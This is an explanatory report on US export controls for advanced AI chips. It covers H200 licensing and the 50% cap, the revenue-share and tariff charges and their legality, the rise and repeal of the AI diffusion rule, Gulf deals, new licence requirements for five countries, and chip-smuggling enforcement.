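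The exporter also has to certify that the sale won't delay existing or new American orders for any of its advanced chips. Production for China may not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Nvidia could hardly promise this for newly made H200s. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, and in early 2026 Nvidia's finance chief still expected shortages of its advanced products, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. The conditions are much easier to meet with chips already in a warehouse, and Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of them.

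BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. It allowed 29.7 minutes for each, its standard figure for the form, but collecting all this evidence would take longer.

### The 50 percent cap

The exporter must also show that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. BIS measures shipments by the amount of product in its introduction to the rule, but by total TPP in the regulation. Both measures give the same ratio for a single model such as the H200, because every unit has the same TPP.

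Suppose Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s for use in the United States by the day it applies. Their combined TPP is 800,000 × 15,832, or about 12.7 billion. Half of that, about 6.3 billion, equals 400,000 H200s. If 250,000 have already gone to China, the new licence can cover at most 150,000. If American customers later buy another 100,000, Nvidia can apply to send 50,000 more.

The count goes back to when the chip first went on sale, so the cap can never fall, even after American companies have thrown away their old H200s. It stops rising once they have moved on to newer chips. The rule counts only chips for use in the United States, which excludes H200s that an American cloud company runs in Ireland.

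A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so a cap of half of American sales would allow no exports of it. Nvidia would therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for an ordinary H200 than for a weaker chip made specially for China. This reverses the incentive that produced the A800, the H800 and the H20, and makes Nvidia less likely to be left with chips that it can't sell anywhere else. The drawback is that Chinese buyers get a much better chip.

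The cap compares sales of one model in the two countries, so it is a poor measure of their relative computing power. AMD's MI325X has a separate cap, and neither cap counts Chinese chips, smuggled chips or the Blackwell chips that American companies have bought since.

### What happened to the H200

Nvidia received a licence for a small number of H200s in February 2026. By May the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies as of its June update, but being listed evidently does not rule out a licence.

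On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Approvals continued, and a unit of ZTE was among the latest firms cleared to buy Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). An American denial order had nearly destroyed ZTE in 2018. Kessler said the department had given Congress a confidential list of the applications, so the public can't check who applied for which chips.

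China's planning agency also had to approve each purchase. In August, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, in Tom's Hardware, cited a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Their American licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of those kept off the mainland and directed buyers towards Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

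By the summer, Beijing was restricting H200 imports far more tightly than Washington was. Chinese officials were reportedly considering approvals for fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors and save the H200s for training. Ten American allowances of 100,000 chips each would total a million.

About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster noted, so these chips should already count towards the cap. If Nvidia exported them all under the January rule, it must have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to users in the United States.

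Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At about $27,000 per chip, the price Reuters had reported for Chinese customers, that is roughly 90,000 H200s, so most of the stock in Hong Kong was probably still unsold. Chinese companies did want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

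Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced on November 17 that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's limits are one plausible cause, and pressure from Washington is another, because four days earlier Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that Trump wanted China to get nothing above the H100. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

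Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. That alone would mean little, because in August Nvidia had assumed no such revenue for the following quarter and then sold $2.4 billion worth. Those sales were about 2% of the $115.8 billion Nvidia took in that quarter, so the company can easily do without them.

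Chips that need no licence, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, may matter more. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If the published limits for data-centre chips apply to the card, its TPP is probably below 2,400. Three million cards at that limit would have the combined TPP of about 450,000 H200s, though with slower links between them.

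### From a revenue share to a tariff

The first charge came out of a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in August 2025. Trump reportedly told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something" (McKay, *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*). Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales to China and settled for 15%. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308.

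The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter without the April requirement, and that a 15% share would have been $1.1 billion. Nvidia actually sold $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, so the share would have been at most $7.5 million.

The government never published a rule setting out how or when the companies should pay. Nvidia warned investors that the demand could raise its costs, lead to lawsuits and help competitors that didn't have to pay. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that her company was prepared to pay the 15%.

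The 25% charge on the H200 has a firmer legal form. Trump imposed it on January 14, 2026, as an import tariff, which the importer owes when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

| | Revenue share | Import tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | H20 and MI308 | H200, MI325X and anything very similar |
| Rate | 15% of revenue from sales to China | 25% of the value declared at import |
| When it is due | Never set in a published rule | When the chips enter the United States |
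| Legal basis given | None published | Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 |

The 25% tariff can come to less than 25% of what the Chinese customer pays, although news reports often describe it as a 25% cut of each sale. Customs officers normally calculate it from the price in the sale that brought the goods into the United States, which may be lower. If Nvidia sells an H200 for $27,000 and its value at import is $15,000, the tariff is $3,750, or about 14% of the final price.

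The tariff also moves the risk to the importer, who pays before knowing whether Beijing will let the chips in. Under a revenue share, Nvidia owes nothing until it makes a sale. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong followed the route that the rule requires, someone has already paid duty on all of them.

Charging for licences also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts for security reasons. The Tax Policy Center expected the 15% charge to be hard to collect and to encourage smuggling, because smugglers would not pay it. The charge would also make American chips more expensive than Chinese ones, which works against the aim of keeping Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia.

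### The Export Clause

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied it strictly. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The government had called the charge a user fee, but the Court held that it "bears the indicia of a tax", as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* recounted. Shippers with more valuable cargo paid more, even if they used the harbour in the same way as others.

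The 15% charge on Nvidia has the same defect at 120 times the rate. The Cato Institute explained that a user fee is allowed only if it compensates the government for services it supplies. BIS supplies a service when it reviews an application, but its entire 2025 budget was about $191 million, less than a fifth of what 15% of H20 sales in one good quarter would have raised.

The government could answer that the clause, read literally, restrains Congress, and here the President imposed the charge. Clark Packard of the Cato Institute made this point to Reason (2025), but he also saw a serious separation-of-powers problem. The point doesn't help the government much, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. If Congress did not authorise the charge, the President needs some other authority for it.

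The government has a better argument based on where the chips ship from. The Export Clause bars taxes on goods exported "from any State", and an H20 that goes directly from Taiwan to China never enters a US state, so a court could find that the clause doesn't apply. The Cato Institute replied that even then, no statute would authorize the payment.

The companies also agreed to pay, but they did so because they needed licences that only the government could grant. Courts don't generally let officials demand, in exchange for a permit, something that the Constitution forbids them to take.

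The H200 tariff is harder to challenge because the Constitution plainly allows duties on imports, even on goods that happen to be exported later. But under Supreme Court decisions from the late nineteenth century onwards, it forbids taxes imposed because goods are going abroad.

The details of the tariff suggest that it works as a charge on chips bound for China. It covers two narrow bands of chips. The first, which includes the H200, runs from a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s. The second, which includes the MI325X, runs from 20,800 to 21,100 with 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so an importer pays 25% on an H200 bound for Shanghai but nothing on one bound for a data centre in Virginia. Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim nearly all the duty they paid,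 so the charge raises money only if the government refuses that refund.

A court would probably uphold the charge if it judged it by its form, as an ordinary import duty. But a court that considered who pays would see a tax on exports to China. That seems closer to how the arrangement works, especially since Trump announced the 25% as a condition of selling to China before anyone called it a tariff.

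### The ban on licence fees and the tariff statute

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bans any charge for the "submission, processing, or consideration of any application for a license", as former officials pointed out to Export Compliance Daily (2025). One of them, Thea Kendler, who had run licensing at BIS, called the legal authority for the revenue share "murky", even if the deal was separate from the licensing process.

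If BIS would not have approved the application without the promise of payment, the payment was part of how it considered the application. The government could argue that the 15% paid for the permission itself and not for handling the application, but that distinction is weak.

ECRA is a weaker basis for challenging the tariff. Customs collects the money, the duty is owed whether or not BIS later grants a licence, and the January licensing rule doesn't mention the tariff. Opponents would have to show that the two measures are one scheme, and they have some evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* treats the tariff and the licensing rule as a single "Chips Arrangement", and the White House said the chips would come to the United States for a "security review" and be charged the 25% tariff on arrival.

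Section 232 lets the President "adjust" imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging fees on imported oil, and courts have rarely second-guessed a President's use of it since. The government can therefore charge money under this law, but it is doubtful that a tax on chips bound for China fits the law's purpose. The law usually addresses too much dependence on foreign goods. These chips enter the country only because another part of the government requires it, and taxing them before they leave again for China does nothing to make Americans buy fewer Taiwanese chips.

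A Lawfare article argues that both the 15% and the 25% charges are illegal. The case against the 15% revenue share is much stronger, because the government never named a statute that permits it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out one possible basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which BIS also cites for its chip rules. The court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, but its ruling did not affect Section 232.

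### Who could sue

The obvious plaintiffs are the companies that pay. Exporters brought the Supreme Court's main Export Clause cases of the 1990s to get their money back. But Nvidia and AMD depend on BIS for future licences, and a company that sued over the 25% charge could lose all its sales to China. The Cato Institute said in August 2025 that a challenge might not come soon for this kind of reason, and The Philadelphia Inquirer said it was unclear who would bring one.

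Lawfare's contributors argued that states can sue as well as companies. A state would have to show a concrete injury from the charge, which is difficult when the money comes from a chipmaker's sales abroad. BIS is exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, but a plaintiff can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. A claim over the tariff would have to be filed in the Court of International Trade in New York, generally within two years of the payment.

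No court is known to have ruled on either charge as of early December 2026. Few new payments are likely after Nvidia's halt. But if the company has given up on selling H200s to China, it has less to lose by suing for a refund of the duty on those it has already imported.

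## Deciding which other countries may buy

If BIS won't license a chip for export to China, a Chinese company can still get access to it through a buyer in Dubai or Kuala Lumpur, who can resell the chip or rent out its computing power. Requiring licences for more countries reduces that risk. But every refusal loses an American company a sale and annoys a government whose help Washington needs to catch smugglers. BIS has changed its approach to balancing these concerns several times.

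### The first extension and the data-centre programme

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement for AI chips from China and Macau to other countries of concern. These included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Vietnam, but not Malaysia or Singapore. The Gulf states mattered most because they had the money and electricity for very large data centres. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, had used Huawei equipment but agreed to remove it, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company.

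A large data centre adds chips in stages, so its owner could need one licence after another. In October 2024 BIS offered an alternative by opening its validated end user (VEU) programme to data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, four departments can ask an applicant for its current and potential customers, its security plans and its dealings with companies on the Entity List, and the host government has to assure Washington that the technology will be safe. After approval, the data centre reports its stock of chips, its customers and their use of the chips twice a year, and may have to admit American inspectors.

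This approach lets a careful operator in a risky country buy chips, but it is slow because officials have to examine each operator and negotiate with each government.

### Three groups of countries

BIS released the AI diffusion rule a week before President Biden left office in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send any chip in 3A090.a to any country, but eased that requirement depending on where the buyer was.

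| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based there, if they certified that they would not pass the chips on |
| Middle group | Every other country outside the restricted group | Limits on quantity |
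| Restricted | Macau and Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial, as before |

Eligibility depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where its data centre was. A Polish company with a data centre in Germany could not use the exception for partners, though it could expect BIS to approve a licence.

Each country in the middle group had a national allocation for 2025 to 2027, measured in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allocation came to:

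790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

The same allocation would cover only about 21,900 of the newer B200s, because BIS counted computing power rather than chips. It was a cumulative ceiling on the chips installed under ordinary licences by the end of 2027. BIS would presume approval for applications up to the ceiling and refuse those above it, according to Hogan Lovells. India and Malta had the same allocation. A government could double its allocation by giving Washington satisfactory security assurances.

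Buyers in the middle group could get chips outside the national allocation in two ways. One was the Low Processing Performance exception for small orders, which let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the chips' owner, not through a distributor, and notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

The other was VEU status, which BIS split into two tiers. A company from a middle-group country could become a "national" VEU, with its own allocation in each country where BIS approved it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that chips bought under a company's allocation would not count against the host country's.

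| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, with the largest increase for assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National VEU, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National VEU, per company per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 |

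The VEU limit rose eightfold because BIS wanted to keep these companies' clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need.

Companies based in partner countries could become "universal" VEUs and build data centres almost anywhere under one authorisation. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one non-partner country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. One that owned the equivalent of a million H100s, for example, could install up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

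### The control on model weights

A trained model's weights are a file that a thief can copy in hours, so restricting chips does little if someone steals a model trained on them. The diffusion rule therefore created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would presumptively deny licenses to export these weights to companies based outside the partner countries.

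A single country's allocation was enough to reach that threshold. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 50,000 of them could do 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS expected the most advanced models to need far more than that by 2027.

The control did not cover models whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since restricting those would achieve little. A Chinese company could therefore loosen the American control by publishing a model better than any already published. Using a model over the internet needed no licence, because the customer did not receive the weights.

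BIS also claimed authority over model weights that foreign companies produced on controlled chips. American cloud companies had to ask certain foreign customers training such a model whether they planned to export it. According to the AGORA copy of the rule, a cloud company could be aiding a violation if the customer then exported the model without a licence.

### The case for a worldwide rule

BIS gave three main reasons for regulating exports to countries that were not adversaries. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. Model weights and chips could be stolen or diverted even in an allied country. BIS also wanted the largest clusters and the models trained on them to stay in the United States and places it considered low-risk.

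A worldwide rule is harder to evade than a list of suspect countries. If BIS restricts Malaysia, a smuggler can set up in Thailand, and officials then have to notice the change and write another rule. The licence requirement and certifications would also have let BIS see who owned large numbers of chips. Foreign data centres would have had a reason to improve their security, because VEU status allowed much larger purchases.

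The small-order exception was the obvious weak point because a smuggler could register many companies and buy up to 1,700 H100s through each. Anthropic, an American AI company, supported the rule and asked BIS in April 2025 to lower that limit.

### Objections from companies and the middle group

Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and Oracle warned that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft, which stood to benefit from universal VEU status, also objected to the quantity limits. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group would look to other suppliers if they could not count on American supply.

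That concern was reasonable for the long term but weaker for 2025. Huawei could not make enough AI chips for China, let alone for export, so a middle-group country that refused American terms had few alternatives. The limits would also not have affected most universities and ordinary companies, because few of them need 1,700 H100s in a year.

Ranking countries did more diplomatic damage. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were partners, and Poland, a NATO ally, was in the same group as Saudi Arabia. The European Commission complained that the rule treated members of a single market differently. The split would also have been awkward to enforce, because goods normally cross from Germany into Poland without a customs check.

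A uniform allocation was easy to administer but barely reflected differences in risk between countries. Switzerland received the same allocation as countries with much weaker customs services, unless the Swiss government negotiated an increase.

### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which, according to Morrison Foerster, industry and American partners and allies had protested. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day. Humain, a new Saudi state-owned AI company, announced that it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips as the first stage of a much larger order. Two days later, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and American companies would help run it.

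Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42's share over three years would be 300,000 chips. If each had the TPP of a B200, their combined TPP would be 10.8 billion, more than twice what the diffusion rule would have let one national VEU install in a country by 2027.

The agreements did not remove the licence requirement, and approvals took much longer than the announcements suggested. Microsoft received licences in September 2025 for its own data centres in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip is counted at the B200's TPP, each company's limit was about 1.26 billion TPP, well above the old national allocation.

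Negotiating with one government at a time let Washington ask for things it could not require through a general rule, such as Emirati investment in American data centres. Washington could also fit the security terms to each buyer. But this approach favoured countries with money to invest, and other governments could not read the terms to work out how to get the same treatment.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

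The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the national allocations and the exceptions for partners and small orders, according to the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The article also reported that BIS had deleted the VEU framework for data centres.

The older licence requirement for the Gulf and other countries of concern is back in the regulations. BIS also kept both the wide reach of its foreign direct product rule for AI chips and a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Under its 2025 terms, the exception lets private companies receive controlled chips to develop, build or store products, if neither the company nor its parent is in Macau or a D:5 country and the finished products are going to customers outside those places. A factory must keep a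 count of the chips that enter and leave. Without this exception, a server maker in Thailand could need a licence for every delivery of chips it assembles for American customers.

### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

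In these five countries, the requirement does not apply to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports. Gayed gave December 1 as the start of the first monthly reporting cycle. The next table shows how this applies to an H200 server going to data centres with different owners, leaving aside the separate control on remote access.

| Owner's headquarters | Data centre in Germany | Data centre in Malaysia | Data centre in the UAE |
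|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence | No licence, but reports | Licence |
| Germany | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysia | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| China | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The exclusion for American-owned companies has a security rationale, because BIS can investigate and punish them more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company order the same server for neighbouring buildings, only the Malaysian company has to wait for a licence.

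The new rule is a restriction for Malaysian buyers without a Chinese parent, who could in practice buy AI chips without a licence until November 2026. Gayed called it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, but that is true only by comparison with the diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced. For small purchases, the new rule is stricter than even the diffusion rule, under which a Malaysian university could have bought an eight-chip server through the small-order exception.

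Malaysia has the most to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government first asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements. On December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His objection could make Malaysian officials less willing to help enforce the rule, though it does not change the exporter's legal duty.

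Singapore replied more cautiously. Its government called the country a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

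### Promoting American AI abroad

While BIS decides which sales to restrict, another part of the Commerce Department is supposed to encourage them. On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which would help groups of companies sell complete AI systems abroad. The order described a package with five parts:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
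- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, education or farming

An industry consortium submits a proposal that names the target countries, explains who will build, own and operate the data centres, and lists the federal help it wants. The Commerce Secretary consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office, then chooses which proposals become "priority" packages. A group of agencies under the Secretary of State coordinates support for these packages, which can include government loans and guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk and money for feasibility studies.

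The order requires each package to comply with the export controls even if it has priority status, so BIS can refuse the chips for a data centre that another office is helping to finance. G42 and Humain received their approvals through BIS licensing, not this programme. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention exempting priority packages from the five-country requirement.

The two policies conflict most directly over who owns the data centre. Many governments want local companies to own the computing power their hospitals and ministries depend on. In the five countries, a package with a local owner needs a licence, while one with an American owner generally doesn't. Consortia therefore have a reason to propose American ownership, even where a government would prefer to buy the system outright.

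Frequent rule changes also make American systems harder to sell. In less than two years, the United States set a national allocation for Malaysia that never took effect, then required no licence for most buyers there, then imposed a licence requirement with no published allocation. A government planning a data centre that will run for a decade has to allow for another change, and a Chinese supplier with weaker chips can present itself as more reliable.

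Vetting individual operators would ease both problems, because a Malaysian or Singaporean company could earn reliable access by meeting published security standards. The 2024 data-centre programme offered roughly the "trusted access" that Teo requested. If BIS has deleted that programme, as Gayed reported, local companies in the five countries must rely on ordinary licences.

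## Stopping smuggling and remote access

An export licence is ineffective if the buyer passes the chips on or lied about its identity. Chinese companies have got around the controls by buying smuggled chips, buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and renting chips in data centres abroad. Smuggling was illegal from the start, but BIS did not restrict purchases by subsidiaries until November 2023 and did not restrict most renting until November 2026.

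### How many chips smugglers move

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2025, its researchers estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, so researchers must rely on scattered public evidence.

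A month later the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. It found servers with eight B200s on sale for about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips, a rate of about 65,000 a year. That is less than half the CNAS median, but a B200 has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so the two figures could represent similar amounts of computing power.

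Either amount would be important to China because Huawei was expected to make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but a Texas businessman pleaded guilty to diverting chips that October.

### Prosecutions and penalties

The table shows four of the main American cases. Apart from the guilty pleas, these are prosecutors' allegations.

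| Announced | Defendants | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Two people who ran a small company, ALX Solutions | Shipping H100s and other chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025, Florida | Four people | Sending 400 A100s to China and trying to send H100 and H200 systems |
| December 2025, Texas | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, who pleaded guilty, and two other people | Exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s |
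| March 2026, New York | Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder | Diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought $2.5 billion of them |

Many cases involve false paperwork about the goods or the customer. In the New York case, prosecutors also allege that the defendants used dummy servers to mislead inspectors. The indictment did not charge Supermicro itself.

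Prosecutors announced the Texas case on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. The H200 still needed a licence, so Trump's decision did not excuse the defendants, but it made it harder to explain how dangerous the government considered the chip.

Other governments prosecute too. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Its authorities valued the servers at about $390 million. The men were accused of lying to the suppliers, because breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore.

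*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, involving billions of dollars of chips. It also says that export-control penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but does not explain how the departments measured this. The figure is unlikely to refer to total penalties, because Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion.

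The known penalties are large enough to worry a manufacturer. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking machines to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary without licences. That was roughly twice the machines' value, the most the law allows. Cadence's penalty was higher in proportion to its sales because the company also faced a criminal case.

### Investigators and inspections

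BIS has few people to police a trade this large. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one covered most of Southeast Asia. Congress raised its budget by almost a quarter for 2026, to $235 million, but the budget also pays for licensing and for enforcing controls on all other goods.

In an end-use check, an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. BIS completed about 1,500 checks of all kinds in fiscal year 2023. BIS needs the host government's cooperation to carry out a check, and a visit only shows where a server was that day. If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further exports harder. It can also issue a temporary denial order to stop a suspect from receiving American goods during an investigation.

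Technology could partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments they considered high-risk. Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location, but it is optional, and someone hiding chips has no reason to turn it on.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, in 2024, after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

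*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and said some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). There were no public charges as of December 1, 2026, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026).

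Sending restricted chips to China without a licence would have been a crime, but renting them out from a data centre in Southeast Asia was generally lawful at the time, unless Megaspeed needed a licence to buy the chips because its ultimate parent was Chinese.

Members of Congress are also examining how the Commerce Department handled the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the senior Democrats on two House committees asked whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether officials had halted the inquiry, and set a December 1 deadline for answers. Public Trust Tracker noted that most of the public account of those events comes from unnamed officials. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

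Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List 17 months after the inspection, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). BIS doesn't need proof of a crime to list a company, and a listing would have bound every supplier, while Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia. But agencies normally step back while prosecutors build a criminal case, and an early listing could have warned anyone still under investigation.

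### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

The October 2022 controls depended on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could have its Singapore subsidiary buy H100s for a data centre there, and the seller needed no licence. BIS closed this route in November 2023 with the headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are.

A drafting change later put the test in doubt. BIS originally placed it in § 744.23 of the EAR, among the end-use controls, but the AI diffusion rule moved it to § 742.6, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains. So when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, the only text requiring these licences was text that rule had added.

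BIS said in its May 31, 2026, guidance that the license requirement had applied continuously since 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department itself "created the opening" with its 2025 announcement. Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in the year between the announcement and the guidance.

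BIS has the better legal argument. The requirement predated the diffusion rule and stayed in the regulations throughout, and a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. But an exporter could reasonably have read the announcement to mean that the requirement no longer applied, and BIS could have prevented that with one sentence in 2025.

BIS also seems to have expected that some chips had already been shipped without the necessary licence. It told data centres that may have received such chips that they could keep using, storing and servicing them "until further notice". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), this applies to "bona fide" operators who otherwise follow the EAR. The permission spares them from shutting down, but it doesn't make the original sale lawful.

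The November 2026 rule treats the headquarters test as existing law, so the only remaining doubt is whether the test applied to past sales. The test still doesn't apply if a Chinese company's American subsidiary buys H200s for a data centre in Virginia, because nothing is exported. In a letter of November 12, senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with such subsidiaries, EconoTimes reported.

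### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends in work and receives results, but the computer stays where it is. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server, as long as they could not download it or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

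This fits the ordinary meaning of "export", but it left a large gap once AI developers cared more about using chips than owning them. A Chinese developer that rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia can train the same model as one that owns them, then download the weights.

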